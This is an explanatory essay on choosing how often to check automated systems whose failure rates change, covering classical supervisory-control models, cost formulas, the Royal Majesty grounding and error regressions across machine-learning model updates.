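# Changing failure rates and the limits of a fixed checking rate

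## How a checking rate is calculated and what it holds constant

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, control-room staff with a chemical plant, and a growing number of office workers with software that drafts, sorts or classifies for them. Most of these people also have other work to do, so in deciding how often to check the automation, they have to weigh the time checking takes from that work against the failures they would miss.

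Engineers and psychologists have tried since the 1950s to calculate how often an operator should check a system. Their formulas differ, but each needs a failure rate, and the classical ones treat that rate as constant. In practice the rate changes. Bad weather, a broken sensor, a software update or a run of inputs unlike any the system has handled before can all alter it. A checking rate that was right may therefore be wrong within days, without anything on the operator's screen to show it.

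Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described normal supervision as essentially a search task in which the operator knows what value each variable should have and how much error is tolerable, and scans the displays to see that everything is in range. Because of the body's limits, a person can in practice take in only one display at a time, and a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. Looking costs money, such as the observer's wages, but Moray, an engineering psychologist, thought a different drawback was more interesting: the risk that something important happens on one source while the operator is examining another.

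A *check* is an inspection that shows whether the system or one of its outputs is correct. The *checking rate* is the number of checks per hour, or the share of outputs checked. The *failure rate* is how often the system fails, per hour of running or per output. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the automation is correct, so a classifier that errs on 2% of its cases has a reliability of 98%. A process is *stationary* if its statistics, including the failure rate, do not change over time. Individual outcomes of a stationary process can still be unpredictable, as with a fair coin, whose odds are the same on every toss. In later work, Moray used *eutactic* for an operator who checks at the optimal rate and *complacent* for one who checks less often than that, so both terms apply only if an optimal rate exists.

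### Faults that last until someone finds them

Moray defined a failure as a permanent change in a system's behaviour that keeps its outputs out of range long enough to need outside intervention. Examples include a stuck valve and a data feed that has silently stopped updating. Such a *persistent fault* keeps doing harm until someone finds it, so the loss depends on how long the fault has been running when the next check comes.

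Suppose that a check costs c, that an undetected fault costs k for every hour it lasts, and that faults arise at a rate of λ per hour. The operator checks every τ hours, so the checks themselves cost c/τ per hour. To find the losses, take one interval between two checks. A fault begins somewhere in it with a probability of about λτ. It is as likely to begin early as late, so on average it runs for half the interval, τ/2, before the check puts an end to it. The expected loss in the interval is therefore λτ × kτ/2, and dividing by τ gives the loss per hour. Together:

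cost per hour = c/τ + kλτ/2

A longer interval shrinks the cost of checking and swells the cost of undetected faults. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/τ² + kλ/2, equals zero, and solving for τ gives the best interval:

τ* = √(2c/(kλ))

The optimal interval τ* is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so if faults become four times as frequent, the operator should check only twice as often. Substituting τ* into the cost formula gives a minimum cost of √(2ckλ) per hour, half from checks and half from faults going unnoticed.

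Suppose a check takes 1 minute of the operator's time (c), each hour that a fault goes undetected loses the equivalent of 20 minutes (k), and the failure rate λ is 0.001 per hour, or one fault in a thousand hours of running. Then 2c/(kλ) = 2/(20 × 0.001) = 100, and the best interval between checks is the square root of this, 10 hours. At that interval, checks take 0.1 minutes per hour of running and undetected faults lose another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Checking every hour or every hundred hours would raise the total to about 1 minute per hour, nearly all of it from checks that find nothing in the first case and from faults in the second.

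The derivation assumes that λτ is small. Without that approximation, the expected time that a fault runs undetected within one interval is τ − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ hours. With the numbers above, λτ is 0.01 and the exact expression gives 0.0498 hours against 0.05 from the approximation, a negligible difference. For long intervals or fragile systems the approximation fails because it predicts an hourly loss that grows without limit, whereas a system that is always broken loses only k per hour. The exact expression also gives a limit on how long a worthwhile check can take. A repair gives 1/λ hours of good running on average, which saves k/λ, so a check that takes longer than k/λ is never worth doing. In the example k/λ is 20,000 minutes, far longer than the one-minute check.

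The formula also assumes that a check always reveals a fault, that repair follows at once and leaves the system as good as before, and that faults go unnoticed between checks. The constant failure rate λ appears under the square root, and it is also the reason for spacing the checks evenly. When the rate is constant, a system that has run for nine hours since its last clean check is no more likely to break in the next hour than one that passed a check a minute ago. If faults clustered after a restart or during storms, for example, the operator would do better to check more often at those times.

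With λτ at 0.01, about 99 checks in 100 find nothing. Moray feared that operators would come to treat very rare events as impossible and stop checking the relevant displays altogether. Classical learning theory predicts this, since a habit of looking tends to die out if it never turns anything up. He suggested a computer that logs which displays operators have called up and prompts them about any they have neglected for a long time. Someone must still decide how long is too long, which again requires the formula and a value for λ.

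### Errors that end with a single output

Much automated work instead produces *isolated errors*, which do their damage once and leave other outputs unaffected. A program that reads invoices may get one amount wrong and the next two hundred right. Finding an error in invoice 41 doesn't prevent one in invoice 42. Because there is no ongoing fault for a check to cut short, the interval between checks plays no part in the calculation.

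What matters is each output by itself. Let p be the probability that it is wrong and L the loss if a wrong output goes through. Leaving it alone costs pL on average. Checking it costs c, and the check prevents the loss if the output turns out to be wrong. So the rule is:

check if pL > c

Checking saves time on average when the failure rate p is above c/L, where c is the time a check takes and L is the time lost when an error slips through. If a check takes 1 minute and a missed error wastes 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At a failure rate of 3%, an unchecked output loses 1.5 minutes on average, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. At 1%, the expected loss is only half a minute, so the check takes more time than it saves. If the reviewer catches only four errors in five, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

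It may seem natural to compromise and check, say, one output in ten. With a known and constant p this is never better than both extremes. If the operator checks a share s of the outputs, picked at random, the average cost per output is

sc + (1 − s)pL

which is a straight line in s, and a straight line has its lowest point at one of its ends. At p = 1%, checking a tenth of the outputs costs 0.55 minutes per output against 0.5 for checking none. At p = 3% it costs 1.45 against 1 for checking all. Only at exactly 2% does the share make no difference. Hence the operator should check everything or nothing. (If the outputs differ in some visible way, so that the operator can tell a 1% case from a 5% case beforehand, the rule applies to each case with its own p, and the share of checked outputs is simply however many lie above the threshold.)

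Under an all-or-nothing rule, the best checking rate stays the same over wide ranges of the failure rate. The operator checks everything at a failure rate of 5% and also at 20%. This may help explain a result that otherwise looks odd beside the square-root formula. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson assigned costs to how people divided their attention in a simulated flight task with one automated component, and found that the best strategy was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. Their task differs from the invoice problem, and their result may have a different explanation. Still, an optimal checking rate can stay constant over a range of failure rates and then jump at a threshold.

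Firms and laboratories routinely inspect samples, which is consistent with the argument above because a sample gives information about p. Suppose the operator does not know p and thinks it equally likely to be 0.5% or 3%. The average is 1.75%, just under the threshold, so without more information his best course is to check nothing and lose an expected 0.875 minutes per output. If he knew p, he would check nothing at 0.5%, losing 0.25 minutes per output, and check everything at 3%, spending 1 minute per output. The average of the two is 0.625 minutes. Knowing p would therefore save up to 0.25 minutes per output, or more than four hours over a thousand outputs. A sample of a hundred checks takes 100 minutes but saves an average of 87.5 minutes by catching errors, so the information takes only 12.5 minutes net to obtain.

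Checking a share of the outputs is therefore worthwhile only as a way to learn p. This assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking it. Once p is known and certain not to change, the sampling can stop. If p can change, the operator can't rely on what they learned last month, and some sampling has to continue for as long as the system runs.

### What the classical models hold constant

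The two rules above are simple relatives of models that researchers built in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly for pilots. In those models, a person reads moving pointers and must look at each one again before it leaves its acceptable range. Instead of λ, the models use the statistics of the moving signal, which they hold constant.

John Senders, a psychologist who studied how people distribute their gaze, started from the bandwidth of a signal, which is the highest frequency at which it varies. A theorem of communication engineering states that a signal with bandwidth W can be reconstructed from 2W evenly spaced readings per second. If the fastest swing of a pointer takes ten seconds, W is 0.1 cycles per second, and an ideal observer must read the pointer every five seconds. The calculation holds W and the rest of the signal's spectrum constant. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation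 of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, derived that spectrum for an instrument "under given system conditions", so the result applies only while those conditions stay the same. They acknowledged that many of their assumptions were not well founded for real situations, but they worried more that real operators seldom reconstruct a signal and mostly want to know whether it has left its limits. The laboratory observers had this simpler task too, and Senders attributed the good fit of the data to the signals all having equal power and equal danger limits. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, a later review, nonetheless lists the linear relation between bandwidth and looking rate among his key findings.

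The 1966 report also contains a rule, similar to pL > c, for an operator who only wants to know whether a signal has passed a limit. The operator looks when the probability of an excursion beyond the limit rises above a threshold, which is set by the cost of looking and the cost of an excursion. Jerome Elkind worked out a version that takes this threshold probability as given. After a reading Y, the best forecast for a moment τ later is ρ(τ)Y, where ρ, the autocorrelation, measures how strongly the signal still resembles its earlier self. The forecast becomes less certain as ρ falls. Suppose the autocorrelation decays exponentially with a time constant of ten seconds, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean and the threshold probability is 1%. The operator can wait 6.7 seconds if the pointer stands at its mean, but only 1.3 seconds if it already stands one standard deviation towards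 the limit. The looking rate therefore adapts to the latest reading, but the mean, the variance and ρ stay fixed, and Elkind stated that the interval can be calculated provided that the autocorrelation is known.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, weighed the value of an observation against the cost of making it. As Moray summarised the rule, an observation is worth most when it is fresh and loses value as the signal drifts away from it, while the cost of looking, spread over the time since the last look, falls the longer the operator waits. The operator should look again when the difference between the remaining value and the cost per unit of time is greatest. The rule holds constant the cost of a look and the curve along which information loses value with age, which depends on an unchanging autocorrelation. Sheridan and Rouse (1971), in *Supervisory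 sampling and control*, tested such behaviour under the same condition. They had people predict the output of a filter fed with random noise, and charged them for each sample and for the squared error of their setting. The process that shaped the noise was always the same, yet people departed from the optimal strategy in consistent ways.

Queueing models start from the fact that several instruments may need reading at once. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, treated the instruments on a jet pilot's panel as competing for his gaze, each with an urgency equal to the risk of leaving it unread. According to Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, Carbonell took the time for one reading as constant, about a third of a second, and modelled each signal as moving up or down in random steps until the pilot's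 control action brought it back. Such a random walk is not stationary, since its spread grows with time, but the distribution of its steps is, and Carbonell needed this constant to calculate how fast the risk builds up. An instrument's importance could differ between flight conditions but was fixed within each one. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, compared the queueing model with the eye movements of three pilots in a flight simulator, treating each phase of the flight, such as a turn, separately. Dividing a changing process into pieces and treating each as stationary is sensible, and it works if somebody knows where to divide it, as a pilot following a flight plan does.

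These papers said little about stationarity. Baron and Kleinman reviewed the whole family of models and criticized them for neglecting, among other things, correlations between instruments, the pilot's own control actions and his peripheral vision. They noted that in Richard Smallwood's model, the pilot has a mental picture of each instrument as noise passing through a "time invariant" filter, meaning one whose properties never change, and that this picture was supposed to be a good approximation of the truth. They did not list time invariance among the limitations. Moray mentioned the issue in passing in 1980, writing that the amount an operator has to process under Sheridan's rule is formidable, all the more so because "many sources may not be statistically stationary in the real world".

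Moray saw this as another burden on an operator who has to learn the statistics by experience. In the experiments with Senders' four dials, beginners looked at the dials in widely differing patterns, and some simply went round the panel clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each dial at close to the calculated frequency and were hardly aware of where they were looking. Moray concluded that observers had in effect formed a model of each dial in their nervous systems. The conditions favoured this learning, because each dial showed random noise of a particular bandwidth that stayed the same throughout.

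## Why failure rates change and what a single checking rate then costs

Few working systems are as steady as the dials in Senders' laboratory. Their failure rates may rise slowly over years, vary with the surroundings, or jump from one hour to the next.

Wear is the familiar cause of gradual drift in failure rates. Bearings roughen, seals harden, and a missile in storage becomes less reliable as some of its parts deteriorate. In *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*, Adachi and Nishida (1983) analysed a machine whose failure rate starts at zero and climbs with age towards 2/A, where A is its mean lifetime. A machine with the same mean lifetime but a constant failure rate would have a rate of 1/A.

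A machine's failure rate can stay roughly constant even when the failure rates of its parts change. In a machine with very many parts, some are new at any moment and others old, and under fairly general conditions the failure rate of the whole machine tends towards a constant. Engineers have found such rates in bus engines and many electronic systems, which supports the classical assumption of a constant rate. That assumption has much less support when something affects the whole system at once.

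Weather can do this. Air traffic controllers use software that suggests how to keep aircraft apart, and a change in the weather can alter how often its advice is right. When the weather clears, the old rate returns, so the system alternates between two failure rates and neither describes it on its own. (A machine-learning model can go through something similar when its inputs change, although nobody has touched the model.)

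A sudden change in a system's failure rate can often be traced to a particular date, when someone installed new software, moved a sensor or replaced a component. Faults that come with a software change tend to surface soon after it, when users first use the program in ways its developers did not test, and they become rarer as people find and repair them. Det Norske Veritas, a society that certifies ships, tests the software of every model of automated ship's bridge and retests it whenever the software changes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Manufacturers also told the board that they worried about keeping such systems sound as owners added or replaced components. This evidence suggests what engineers expect, but it doesn't show how far the failure rate rises after a change. For machine-learning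 models, researchers have measured what changes from one version to the next.

A system can also enter a *degraded mode*, where it keeps working with less information or capability than usual. The failure rate may then jump while the screen still looks normal, as happened on the ship the NTSB was investigating.

### The Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in perfect order, and that finding may well have been correct. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable between the receiver and its antenna came loose. Reception returned for a couple of minutes shortly after one o'clock, then stopped permanently.

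The receiver kept producing positions. Its maker, Raytheon, had designed it in the 1980s, when the satellite system was still incomplete, to fall back on dead reckoning when it had no satellite signal. It then calculated each position by taking the last known one and adding the distance and direction travelled since, according to the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. Satellite positions were accurate to within 100 metres, but dead reckoning took no account of the wind, which blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB calculated that the current from such a wind could carry the ship 8 nautical miles off its track in a day, and the wind's push on the tall superstructure would have added to this. In effect, the failure rate had gone from almost zero to 100%, because every position was now wrong, and by a growing distance.

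The receiver did give some warning. It chirped for one second, much like a wristwatch, and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters for the rest of the voyage. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty fields or a frozen position, but this one sent plausible coordinates that kept changing.

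To catch bad positions, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

Meanwhile the officers appeared to be checking all the time. A company circular required them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, without saying how, and the master had them plot it on a chart every hour using coordinates from the GPS receiver. The map on the radar display used the same coordinates, so it matched the line on the chart. The master came to the bridge several times, looked at both and left satisfied. The hourly plots could not show whether a position was correct, and plotting every five minutes would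 not have changed that.

The officers had a real check available in the same room. The ship carried a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a system that finds positions from radio stations on land, and after the grounding it showed the ship's actual position. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, where Loran is less accurate, and by about 500 metres near the American coast. The ship went 17 miles off track in about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile an hour. In the first hours, the error would have been hard to tell from ordinary disagreement, but by the next morning it would have been obvious to anyone comparing the two. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with an error that must by then have been well over ten miles, and the NTSB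 concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

Shortly before 19:00, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where and when he expected the one that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not confirm it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its track. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights and finally blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did not act on any of these reports. At 22:25, the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

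The echo sounder's shallow-water alarm could also have prevented the grounding. Officers normally set it to go off at 3 metres of water under the keel, but in port they set it to zero because it would have rung constantly. On this voyage, nobody changed it back when the ship left port. The NTSB thought the usual setting might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning.

The crew had also seen GPS fail mostly in other conditions. In port, buildings or the ship's own superstructure could block the signal. The radar map then jumped about, the loud alarm usually went off, and everything was back to normal within a few minutes. An officer who estimated the failure rate from these episodes would have counted only short, noisy failures and had no reason to expect a long, silent one. The NTSB suggested that after three and a half years of good service, the officers may have thought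 they didn't need a second source of positions.

In February 1995, the company moved the antenna to reduce these interruptions, and the crew complained about them much less afterwards. Investigators later found the antenna cable running openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. They never established what had pulled it loose. The move may have made short failures rarer and a lasting one more likely, but the evidence is inconclusive.

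The cost model assigns the same cost k to every hour that a fault goes unnoticed, but the ship's error did no harm for more than 30 hours on the open sea and then did all its damage at once when the ship ran aground. An operator can allow for this by using a higher k near land. The best interval depends on k and λ only through their product, so quadrupling the cost of an undetected hour has the same effect on the schedule as quadrupling the failure rate.

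### The penalty for using the wrong rate

Suppose an operator sets the checking interval for a failure rate λ₀, but the true rate is r times as high. Because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate, the operator's interval is √r times as long as it should be. At the best interval, checks and undetected faults each account for half of the minimum cost. An interval √r times as long divides the cost of checks by √r and multiplies the loss from faults by √r. Therefore:

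actual cost / lowest possible cost = (√r + 1/√r)/2

If the true failure rate is twice the assumed one (r = 2), the operator's cost is only 6% higher than necessary. It is 25% higher for r = 4 and about 110% higher for r = 16. Replacing r by 1/r leaves the formula unchanged, so guessing too low by a given factor raises the cost by the same percentage as guessing too high by that factor.

The best argument for a fixed checking rate, and a strong one, is that a moderately wrong rate adds little to the total cost. Suppose the failure rate varies between 0.001 and 0.016 per hour, a sixteenfold range. If an operator sets the interval for 0.004, the geometric middle, the true rate is never more than a factor of 4 away, and the cost is never more than 25% above the minimum. Tracking the rate within that range can save at most that 25%, minus the cost of the tracking itself. For slow wear, resetting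 the interval every few years may be enough.

The defence weakens when the rate changes by a factor of a hundred. Take the earlier example, in which a check takes 1 minute, each undetected hour of a fault loses 20 minutes and λ is 0.001 per hour, so that the operator checks every 10 hours at a total cost of 0.2 minutes per hour. Now let λ rise to 0.1 while the checks stay 10 hours apart. The penalty formula gives a ratio of 5.05 and a cost of about 10 minutes per hour, but λτ is now 1, far too large for the approximation behind the formula. The exact expression for the time a fault runs undetected gives

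10 − (1 − e^(−1))/0.1 ≈ 3.68 hours

in each 10-hour interval. At 20 minutes per hour this loses 73.6 minutes, or 7.36 per hour of running, and the checks add 0.1. The total is about 7.5 minutes per hour. Checking roughly once an hour would bring it down to about 2. The operator is therefore losing 5.5 minutes in every hour, more than two hours a day, in a system whose checks and faults together used to cost about five minutes a day.

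The opposite mistake, checking every hour when λ is really 0.001, loses less time. As the earlier example showed, it loses about 1 minute per hour, which is also about five times the minimum but only 0.8 minutes more. So although the formula gives the same ratio to the minimum for both errors, an operator who can't tell which of two failure rates applies has good reason to lean towards the higher one.

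### One interval for two conditions

Now suppose the failure rate alternates. For 95% of the hours it is 0.001, and for the other 5%, during storms perhaps, it is 0.1. If the operator can tell which condition holds, the best plan is to check every 10 hours in calm weather and about every hour in storms. The average cost is then

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29 minutes per hour

An operator who has only the overall statistics sees an average failure rate of 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00595. The best checking interval for that rate is 4.1 hours, and the formula for the minimum time lost gives √(2 × 1 × 20 × 0.00595), or about 0.49 minutes per hour. Although the average is accurate, an operator who relies on it loses two-thirds more time than one who uses the best interval for each failure rate.

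The cost is proportional to the average of √λ over the hours with separate intervals, and to the square root of the average λ with one pooled interval. Because the square root curve bends downwards, the average of the square roots is smaller whenever the rate varies. In this example it is 0.046, while the square root of the average is 0.077.

The pooled schedule requires more checks than the better plan, about 0.24 per hour against 0.145, and still loses more to undetected faults. The operator checks more than twice as often as needed in calm weather, but only a quarter as often as the risk justifies in storms. Storms make up 5% of the hours but produce 84% of the faults, and the better plan gives them about a third of the checks.

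These figures use the approximation for small λτ, which slightly overstates the gap. In a storm, a 4.1-hour interval makes λτ equal to 0.41, and the exact expression gives a smaller loss than the approximation. If each storm lasts much longer than the interval between checks, the loss is about 0.46 minutes per hour with the best single interval and still about 0.29 with separate ones. The difference of 0.17 minutes is the most time per hour of running that an operator should spend on a reliable indicator of which condition holds. Over a year of continuous running, it comes to about 25 hours of work, which would justify a weather alert but perhaps not a new sensor.

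### Checking to a timetable

Some changes in the failure rate are predictable. Engineers know roughly how a part wears, an airline knows when each phase of a flight begins, and a software team knows the date of its next release, so they can adjust the checking rate as the failure rate changes.

Let n(t) be the number of checks per hour around time t. The checks cost c·n(t) per hour. Successive checks are 1/n(t) hours apart, so a fault runs for half of that on average and the expected loss per hour is kλ(t)/(2n(t)). Together:

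cost per hour at time t = c·n(t) + kλ(t)/(2n(t))

The cost at each moment depends only on the checking rate at that moment, so the operator can minimise it separately for every t. Setting the derivative c − kλ(t)/(2n(t)²) equal to zero gives

n(t) = √(kλ(t)/(2c))

The density of checks should therefore be proportional to the square root of the failure rate. To schedule checks, the operator adds up the density over the time since the last check and checks again when the sum reaches one. In the storm example, the density is 0.1 checks per hour in calm weather and 1 per hour in a storm. If the storm begins six hours after the last check, the sum is already 0.6, so the next check is due 24 minutes into the storm, with further checks every hour while it lasts.

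The idea of a continuous density goes back to the mathematician Joseph Keller. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan had shown in 1963 how to find the exact sequence of optimal check times, but the calculation can be very laborious. In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), Keller simplified the problem by assuming that checks are frequent enough for a smooth density to describe them. He used the calculus of variations to find the best density, and gave an explicit solution for the case above, where losses are proportional to the time a fault goes undetected.

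The derivation assumes that the failure rate hardly changes between checks. If a storm begins and ends between two checks, that assumption is wrong, and the schedule is only a rough guide.

For a machine that wears, the rule means that checks should get closer together with age. Adachi and Nishida maximise the share of time that a machine is running, and their machine has to stop for each check, so their trade-off differs from the one above, but the intervals still shrink. For a machine with a mean lifetime of 1,000 hours, where a check takes 1 hour, a repair 100 hours and an overhaul 10 hours, their solution puts the first check at about 129 hours, the second 69 hours later and the third 60 hours after that. If the machine is still working at the third check, it gets its overhaul and counts as new.

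The best checking rate also follows a square root when the checks come at random times. Viscolani (1992), in *Random Inspection Schedules with Non-Decreasing Intensity*, considered people who try to avoid being caught, such as a shopkeeper who evades tax and would start paying again just before an inspection that he could foresee. If the failure rate grows with the square of time, the best checking rate in his model eventually grows in proportion to time, provided that the inspectors can increase it fast enough. At a constant failure rate, the best random schedule has a rate of √(kλ/c). With random checks, a fault lasts 1/n hours on average, twice as long as with regular checks at the same rate, and this makes the minimum cost √2 times as high, or 41% more. Random timing would not have helped on the Royal Majesty, because the fault was a loose cable, not a person who could anticipate checks.

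None of this helps when the failure rate changes without notice. Keller also derived a minimax schedule for an operator who does not know the probability of failure. It keeps the worst case as good as possible. Without such a schedule, the operator has to detect the change from the results of the checks, which takes time and may take a great many checks.

### When errors are isolated

For isolated errors, a small change in the failure rate can reverse the decision about whether to check. In the earlier example, a check takes 1 minute and a missed error wastes 50, so the operator should check every output if the failure rate p is above 2% and none if it is below. A rise from 1.9% to 2.1% means the operator should switch from checking nothing to checking everything. Under the square-root rule, the same rise would shorten the interval between checks by about 5%.

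However, an operator who misses such a small change loses very little. At 2.1%, leaving an output unchecked loses 1.05 minutes on average and checking it takes 1 minute, a difference of three seconds. The penalty becomes serious as p moves further from the threshold, because it grows linearly with p rather than with its square root. If p rises from 2% to 10% and the operator still checks nothing, each output loses an average of 5 minutes instead of 1. For persistent faults, by contrast, a fivefold error in the failure rate adds only about a third to the time lost.

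The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless we also know where it starts. A rise from 4% to 16% does not change the best policy. A rise from 1% to 4% is also fourfold, but it crosses the threshold, and an operator who still checks nothing loses twice the minimum time. An operator who makes the opposite mistake, checking every output of a system that has become nearly perfect, wastes at most the minute that each check takes. Failing to check an output that is certain to be wrong takes 49 minutes more than checking it.

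Averaging can waste more time here than it does with persistent faults. Suppose that 95% of outputs have a failure rate of 0.5% and the other 5%, which the operator could recognise, have a rate of 20%. The overall rate is 1.475%, which is below the threshold, so an operator who knows only this figure checks nothing and loses an average of 0.74 minutes per output. Checking only the risky outputs, one in twenty, would reduce the average loss to 0.29 minutes per output, including checking time.

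## How the errors of machine-learning systems change between versions

The developer of a machine-learning system may replace the whole model every few months, whereas machines wear out over years. A *version update* replaces the deployed model or program with another, often under almost the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested that model, is dated 3 September, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days later, on 17 November. Google released four versions of its Gemini Flash model, numbered 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months, according to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026).

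A newer model usually makes errors less often, so an operator may see less need to check its output. Whether less checking is justified depends on where the remaining errors fall.

### Counting the answers that an update breaks

Suppose that, on 1,000 cases with known correct answers, or *labels*, the old model gets 950 right and the new one gets 980, so the failure rate falls from 5% to 2%. The update could have fixed 30 of the old model's 50 errors and introduced none, or it could have fixed all 50 and introduced 20 new ones in cases the old model got right, and the failure rate would be the same.

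A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the number of such cases divided by the number that the old model got right. (Others divide by all cases, which gives a smaller figure.) An older measure looks at the same thing from the other side. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, defined a compatibility score:

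C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right

Sheng and Lu's flip rate is therefore 1 − C. If all 20 errors in the example are new, the models share 930 correct answers, so C is 930/950, or 97.9%, and the flip rate is 2.1%. Under Bansal and colleagues' formula, the score is zero only if the new model fails on every case that the old one got right, so their remark that it is zero when all the errors are new does not follow.

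Accuracy limits the flip rate. If the old model is right on a share a of the cases and the new one on a share b, the new model is wrong on a share 1 − b, so the flip rate can't exceed (1 − b)/a. Very accurate models can therefore have only a few negative flips, though these may make up most of their remaining errors.

An operator who treats all outputs alike can ignore flips, because the rule pL > c uses only the overall failure rate. But flips matter to someone who has learned where the errors are. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs an update that raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

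Some invented numbers show what this can cost. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly and that all 50 of the old model's errors fall among the other 800, a failure rate of 6.25%. With the costs used earlier, 1 minute for a check and 50 for a missed error, checking is worthwhile above 2%. The doctor therefore checks the 800 younger patients and accepts the software's advice on the rest, at a cost of 800 minutes. After the update, all 20 errors fall among the elderly, where the failure rate is now 10%. If she keeps to her habits, she spends 800 minutes on checks that find nothing and loses another 1,000 to missed errors. A model with fewer than half the errors has more than doubled her costs. Had she known where the new errors were, she could have checked only the elderly patients and spent 200 minutes. (In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, an update of this kind did lower the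 joint performance of people and software, even though the software had become more accurate.)

Bansal and colleagues tested how often ordinary retraining introduces new errors by training one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay or whether a patient would die in hospital. The researchers used two common model types, logistic regression and a simple neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The second classifier was better in every case, yet it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right.

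The 40% for logistic regression on hospital deaths is surprisingly low for a yes-or-no question, since tossing a coin would keep half. The measure of improvement may be part of the explanation. It was the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, which rose from 0.68 to 0.77. This depends only on how the classifier ranks the patients. The cutoff between yes and no can move even when the ranking improves, which would change many answers at once. Few developers would deploy a model trained on 200 examples, so the figures are better evidence of what retraining can do than of what happens in a typical release.

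Ordinary training compares the new model's answers with the labels and ignores the old model. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. Their training objective is L + λD, where L is the usual loss, D is the same loss counted only on those cases, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In their tests with logistic regression, the first gains in compatibility reduced predictive performance only a little, and later gains reduced it more. Only the developer can make this trade-off, and a customer who buys access to a finished model has to find out afterwards what has changed.

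### What newer language models lost

Sheng and Lu counted flips in six updates of language models that anyone can download. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. Each model answered every question in six test sets once, always choosing the most probable next word or word fragment, so the answers are reproducible. Sheng and Lu treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately from the other five because the newer model was so much stronger.

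| Test | Kind of task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Share of old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA | multiple-choice questions, harder | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K | simple mathematics | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH | harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval | short programs | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
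| MBPP | short programs | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 2.1 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, a net gain of about 63 correct answers. It got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, and answered correctly roughly 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

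These rates are too high to apply to the best current models. The multiple-choice tests required an answer without any written reasoning, and Qwen2.5 got fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions right. On GPQA, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the old correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and a new model can lose those without getting worse at anything. Where both versions were good, far fewer answers flipped. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 was right about 91% of the time and Qwen3 about 94%. Of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly, Qwen3 got 31 wrong, or 2.6%. Those 31 still made up more than a third of Qwen3's errors, and an operator who knew all the weak spots of the old version would have missed them.

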